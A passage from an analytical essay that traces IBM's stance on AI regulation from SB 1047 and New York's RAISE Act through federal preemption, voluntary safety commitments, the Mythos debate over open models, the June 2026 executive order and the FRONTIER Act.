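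Developers cannot control what other people do to a model after release. The coalition imagined a third party who trains a model on data about biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer never used. It would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for everything such a person adds. But the developer decides whether to publish the weights, and it knows that strangers will modify them. If anything, having no control after release is a reason to test more carefully beforehand. The coalition was right that developers who fear liability may withhold open models that would have done no harm.

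### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the most prominent American attempt at model-based regulation. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version of the bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

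The bill addressed several dangers that use-based rules miss. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights. The developer's safeguards would have had to cover modified copies of the model as well as the original. Someone who modified a model would have become its developer, with the same duties, only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations of further training, which was 30% of the threshold for a new model. The stranger in the cyberattack example would have used far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable precautions. By late August the bill also set a $10 million spending threshold for such modifications, according to Fortune (2024).

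The committee wrote that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That is true in that developers would not have needed the government's permission. But from 2028 the June version would have required them to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, and waiting for one might not have been much different from waiting for a license.

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched in December 2023, publicly raised concerns about the bill in May 2024 and later favoured a veto. In its statement on the veto, it argued that the bill placed "undue burdens" on open-source development, would limit startups' access to advanced models, and would make people rely more on proprietary ones. A common fear was that developers would have to be able to shut down models they had given away. The committee's June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under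 the developer's own control. The Alliance wrote afterwards that its concerns remained, but it cited no particular provision, so it is unclear what the amendments had failed to fix.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Newsom, 2024). This objection is very close to IBM's case for regulating uses. Newsom did not explain in the veto message how considering where a model is deployed would help if someone stole it before deployment.

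Newsom's other main objection was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. If so, the law should probably cover more models. Newsom also rejected delay, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve.

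The governor then convened a working group on frontier models, and a year later signed SB 53, a lighter law that mostly requires transparency. Most of it applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. California thus moved towards entity-based regulation after a veto based partly on deployment context.

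IBM does not appear to have taken a public position of its own on SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The committee's June list of registered opponents includes neither IBM nor the AI Alliance, but it does include the Software Alliance, a trade group with IBM among its members, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". IBM had been making that argument since 2020, though this isn't evidence that it joined the campaign against the bill.

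### New York's RAISE Act

The New York Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill would require companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also bar them from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

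Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the leaders of both houses. It argued that the people who deploy an open model control its use, so it was "infeasible" for the developer to anticipate and prevent misuse. The Alliance predicted that the bill would act as a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It also called the computing threshold "a bad proxy for actual risk".

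The criticism of the threshold is sound. The prediction of a ban is less convincing because, by the Alliance's own account, responsibility depended on what developers could "reasonably foresee and prevent". The Alliance fairly objected that this standard was untested, and companies might well have withheld models until a court tested it. The Alliance also opposed the transparency duties as "layers of busy work", but a company can describe how it tests a model without controlling what others later do with it.

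In a summary of the letter, the AI Alliance called for "risk-based approaches" but did not explain what they would require of a frontier developer. In May, several trade groups had made a more specific request, for "targeted regulatory efforts focused on specific misuse of AI", in a letter available from the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank. The wording is nearly identical to IBM's policy. The Software Alliance again signed, but IBM did not.

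On 23 November, the AI Alliance started running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article in The Verge (Field, 2025), put their likely cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and reported that they may have reached more than two million people. The June letter had explained why open models are hard to regulate, but the advertisements instead warned that the bill would slow an industry with 400,000 jobs.

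Other opponents spent much more. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. The network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had applied "a lot of pressure" during the final negotiations.

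In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of New York's RAISE Act with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators restored some stronger terms in negotiations, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The fines are lower than in the original bill, but the biggest change was removing the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

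That ban might have stopped the release in the cyberattack example, but only if the model could carry out such an attack largely on its own. Field describes the bill's definition of critical harm as otherwise covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The surviving duties still fall on developers, whatever their customers do with the models, so the bill's opponents got a weaker law but not the use-based one the trade groups had asked for.

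IBM's part in the letter and the advertisements is uncertain. It co-founded the AI Alliance and was still a member in December 2025, but the letter's only signatory is "The AI Alliance Association", and it doesn't show which members approved it. The Alliance also includes universities such as Cornell and New York University. Field asked several of them whether they knew about the advertisements, and none answered. Membership is therefore poor evidence that an organisation supported the campaign. It is better evidence for IBM, which helped to create the group and had long argued that duties should fall mainly on those who control how AI is used. Even so, IBM's Darío Gil told Fortune (2023) at the launch that the Alliance was still working out its governance, so founding it did not necessarily give IBM control of its lobbying. Critics can reasonably ask IBM whether it backed the letter and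 the advertisements, but they can't quote either as the words of IBM or of Padilla, who had retired the year before.

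## IBM's position on federal law and government model reviews, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, talked to reporters in Washington about state AI laws. He said IBM wanted federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" a moratorium on state laws had failed, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*.

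### The failed moratorium

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters had put it in that year's large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Krishna explained his regret by saying he wanted federal legislation, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. When Axios asked what rules the federal government should impose, he didn't propose any and said that existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance could be used against anyone who purposely misused AI.

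This is less than IBM had asked for in 2023, when Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. Axios condensed the interview, so Krishna may still have supported that requirement. But fraud laws deal with deliberate misuse, and only after it has happened. Precision regulation was also supposed to cover mistakes that aren't fraud, such as a bank's lending model turning down good applicants.

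Worker and consumer advocates argued that preemption would take away tools that states were already using, and Broadband Breakfast credits those arguments with defeating the moratorium. Policy analysts later warned that a federal law could limit how much protection states offer instead of setting a minimum. The gap in protection would be largest if Congress blocked state laws and then passed none of its own, which is a realistic worry given how rarely it has regulated technology companies.

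IBM can fairly reply that a bank lending in thirty states would rather follow one set of rules than thirty. Its trade group, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), made the point better in January 2026. BSA's *Preemption With Precision* proposed that federal law should override state laws only on issues where Congress has set its own national approach. Congress could then replace California's and New York's rules for frontier models with a federal version, but it couldn't override every state AI law at once. The proposal answers the critics and would have ruled out the moratorium that Krishna missed. BSA did not say whether IBM agreed with it.

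The White House kept pressing for something broader, and in March 2026 it published a framework for legislation. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, Congress would override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but leave in place general fraud and consumer protection laws, the kind Krishna relied on. States could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Government Technology reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, called the framework a "half-measure" that failed to address AI companies' accountability.

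The last of those limits, a ban on state penalties, would give developers some immunity from liability. This is awkward for IBM because one of Krishna's three tenets is that companies that create AI should have no such immunity. IBM does not appear to have commented on it.

### What IBM promised voluntarily

IBM has voluntarily accepted duties that it resisted as legal requirements. In September 2023 it was one of eight companies to join the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, which seven others had signed in July. The signatories promised to ensure their products were safe before release, secure their models and earn public trust, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The July commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more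 powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. Both thresholds depended on how powerful a model was, regardless of how customers used it.

IBM also appears on the list of companies that agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These commitments went further because each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks the company couldn't keep below them. The thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

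IBM seems to have missed that deadline. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and IBM was not among them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes separately in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that IBM "has summarized its existing AI governance". A summary of existing governance is not a threshold at which the company would stop. IBM could say that it has little to set thresholds for because it doesn't build frontier models, but then it is hard to see why it signed.

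Publishing a framework doesn't prove much either. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded them on the Seoul commitments and found every company's risk thresholds vague. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

In 2025 IBM also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. The code helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. In 2021 IBM had asked the EU not to impose most such duties on suppliers of general tools.

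IBM has the best record in the industry on openness about its own models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a team based at Stanford University, gave it 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. The average was 40.69, and the next best were Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. IBM evidently volunteers the disclosures that Montgomery had asked the Senate to require.

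The score measures disclosure, so it can't show whether a model is safe or whether the company's tests were good. A developer could publish alarming results in full and still score well. The score also doesn't cover what the company would do about such results, which the Seoul thresholds were meant to establish. IBM can therefore lead the index and still be missing from METR's list.

### "Open Source, After Mythos"

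In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations rather than the public, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

IBM responded within days with *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026), in which Rob Thomas, who runs its software business, argued that AI was turning from a product into infrastructure on which other systems depend. He accepted that a closed product can move fast and that the risks of Mythos were real, but argued that no single company can foresee every failure or attack on a system that everyone relies on. Open-source software, he wrote, became secure because many people could inspect it, find weaknesses and repair them. He concluded that the same reasoning increasingly applies to AI models,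 and that openness is now "a design requirement".

The argument for openness is right about ordinary software but works less well for Mythos. If a thousand programmers read the code of a web server, one of them may spot a flaw, and everyone can install the repair. The worry about Mythos is its ability to find flaws in other software, rather than a flaw in the model itself. Publishing its weights would let researchers study it, but it would also give attackers that ability at the same time.

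Thomas makes a stronger point about who gets left out. A large bank in Project Glasswing can have Mythos search its code, while a small hospital outside it has to wait. Anthropic later added another 150 organisations, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), but nearly everyone is still left out. If attackers will soon have similar models, making defenders wait leaves them exposed. Whether the wait is justified depends on how long the head start lasts and how many systems people can repair in that time. Thomas discussed neither, and he didn't say that Anthropic should have published Mythos. He wanted openness combined with "serious governance", but he didn't explain what that would require before a release.

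He wrote that open systems "do not destroy value" but move it to implementation, reliability and expertise in particular industries, all of which IBM sells. In November Krishna forecast that within three to five years open-weight models could process 80% of all tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026).

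### The June 2026 executive order

Mythos also changed the discussion in the White House. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, raised the idea of approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. President Trump was due to sign a milder, voluntary order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony and said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

He signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review works as follows:

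1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose together which partners get early access.

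The draft had allowed 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. The final order also bars reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the shorter window, and he and a White House economic official pushed for the licensing clause, while others wanted to make the review compulsory.

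IBM applauded the order the same day. In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) stressed the security of AI and open-source software but said nothing specific about the review. At an Axios event in New York on 3 June, he said the order "hits the Goldilock spot" because it is light and creates no large bureaucracy. He wanted guardrails that let the government "come and intercede" when it has some evidence that something may be too dangerous, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*.

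Krishna also doubted that the review was really optional. He called it "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", because it is hard to refuse a president and the government could stop buying from a company that didn't take part (CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*). The order doesn't mention any such penalty, which Krishna inferred from his understanding of how Washington works. He thought the approach was right.

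### Has IBM moved beyond regulating uses?

IBM's chief executive has praised a government review of AI models that conflicts in one respect with the company's earlier position. Montgomery had warned the Senate against regulating AI apart from its application, but the review depends on what a model can do and happens before any customer has chosen a use. A general model that writes jokes and emails would qualify for review if it were also good enough at breaking into computers.

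Krishna went further than the order, because interceding requires the power to delay or stop a release, and the order doesn't give the government that power. Suppose the developer of the open-weight model in the cyberattack example submits it for review, and the government finds that the model could shut down a water supply. Officials could warn the developer and perhaps threaten to cancel contracts, but the developer could still publish the weights on day 31.

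There are reasons not to read too much into IBM's praise for the order. A voluntary review isn't regulation in the usual sense, and it fits well with IBM's opposition to licensing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also welcomed the order. The burden of review would fall mainly on companies whose models are more capable than IBM's.

Krishna doesn't seem to think he has changed his mind. In another interview, reported in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that banking regulators were "always going to regulate the use case" and that the same was true in healthcare and telecoms. He also accepted national-security reviews of models, as long as they took days or weeks. IBM's policy is now probably best described as binding rules for uses and a quick, informal check for the most powerful models. This is a small but real concession to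 the critics, who had said for years that rules on uses would come too late for some dangers.

In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams argued that the order probably wouldn't change what companies do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. Mehta and Williams also took the order's delay and softer text as evidence of the "astonishing sway" of leading technology executives. Krishna's point about federal contracts partly answers their argument, since contracts give a reluctant company a reason to cooperate. But the main developers were already cooperating, so that incentive would matter only if one of them stopped.

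Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had nearly the opposite worry. He supported the order as a step in the right direction, but told O'Brien that the director of the National Security Agency had too much discretion over which models to examine, and that the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Informal pressure of the kind Krishna described makes this risk worse. A statute would at least set out when the government may intervene and let a company challenge the decision in court.

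### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of such a statute. Obernolte had rejected licences for frontier AI in 2024. The draft would impose binding duties on developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

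Broadband Breakfast describes the draft's main requirements. A developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether the developer was following its plan. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to disclose which risks it had assessed and what it had done about them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

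In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI, but they could still regulate how people use it. The transparency and audit duties would expire with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. Federal duties would replace the state ones, which addresses the main objection to the 2025 moratorium. Critics still objected that development is the stage that matters most for safety.

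The draft would help IBM's competitors more than its customers. Most companies that only use AI would have no duties under its frontier rules, as the law firm McGuireWoods pointed out in *The Great American AI Act* (2026). But IBM's customers would still face different state laws on lending, hiring and other uses, so a bank operating in thirty states would gain little. The relief from state law would go to developers, mainly the frontier developers that IBM competes with. IBM easily meets the revenue threshold, but it would have the heaviest duties only if it trained a model powerful enough to fall under the frontier rules.

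IBM does not appear to have published a response. The trade group BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and asked to discuss its definitions, thresholds and auditing rules. This response was friendlier than its members' earlier opposition to SB 1047 would suggest, but BSA did not attribute it to IBM.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act. In this version, a developer's duties vary with its size, and whether it is covered depends partly on how much it invests in AI research and development, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). This is close to the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a year earlier. The bill would also set a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting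 on catastrophic risk.

### IBM in late 2026

By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for greater government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

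Although IBM had lobbied prominently on AI, it does not appear to have taken a public position on the September appeals, the FRONTIER Act or Sanders's bill as of early December 2026. It may be lobbying in private or leaving the matter to BSA. It may also have little to gain from joining the debate, since a law aimed at a few frontier developers would barely affect its business, and opposing one would put it at odds with a frightened public.

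IBM's executives did talk about regulation abroad. In October Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India and South Asia, praised India for regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment, and called AI governance crucial (IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026)). In New Delhi on 16 November, Krishna told IANS that Europe had over-regulated and that as a result "there is, like, no ecosystem at all" (*India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026)).

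That is an exaggeration, since Europe has AI companies such as Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. It also seems inconsistent with IBM's praise for the EU's draft AI Act in 2021. Krishna may object to the duties that the final Act added for general-purpose models, but he didn't say in the interview which rules he blamed. If he meant the rules on high-risk uses, he was criticising the kind of law that IBM had recommended for years.
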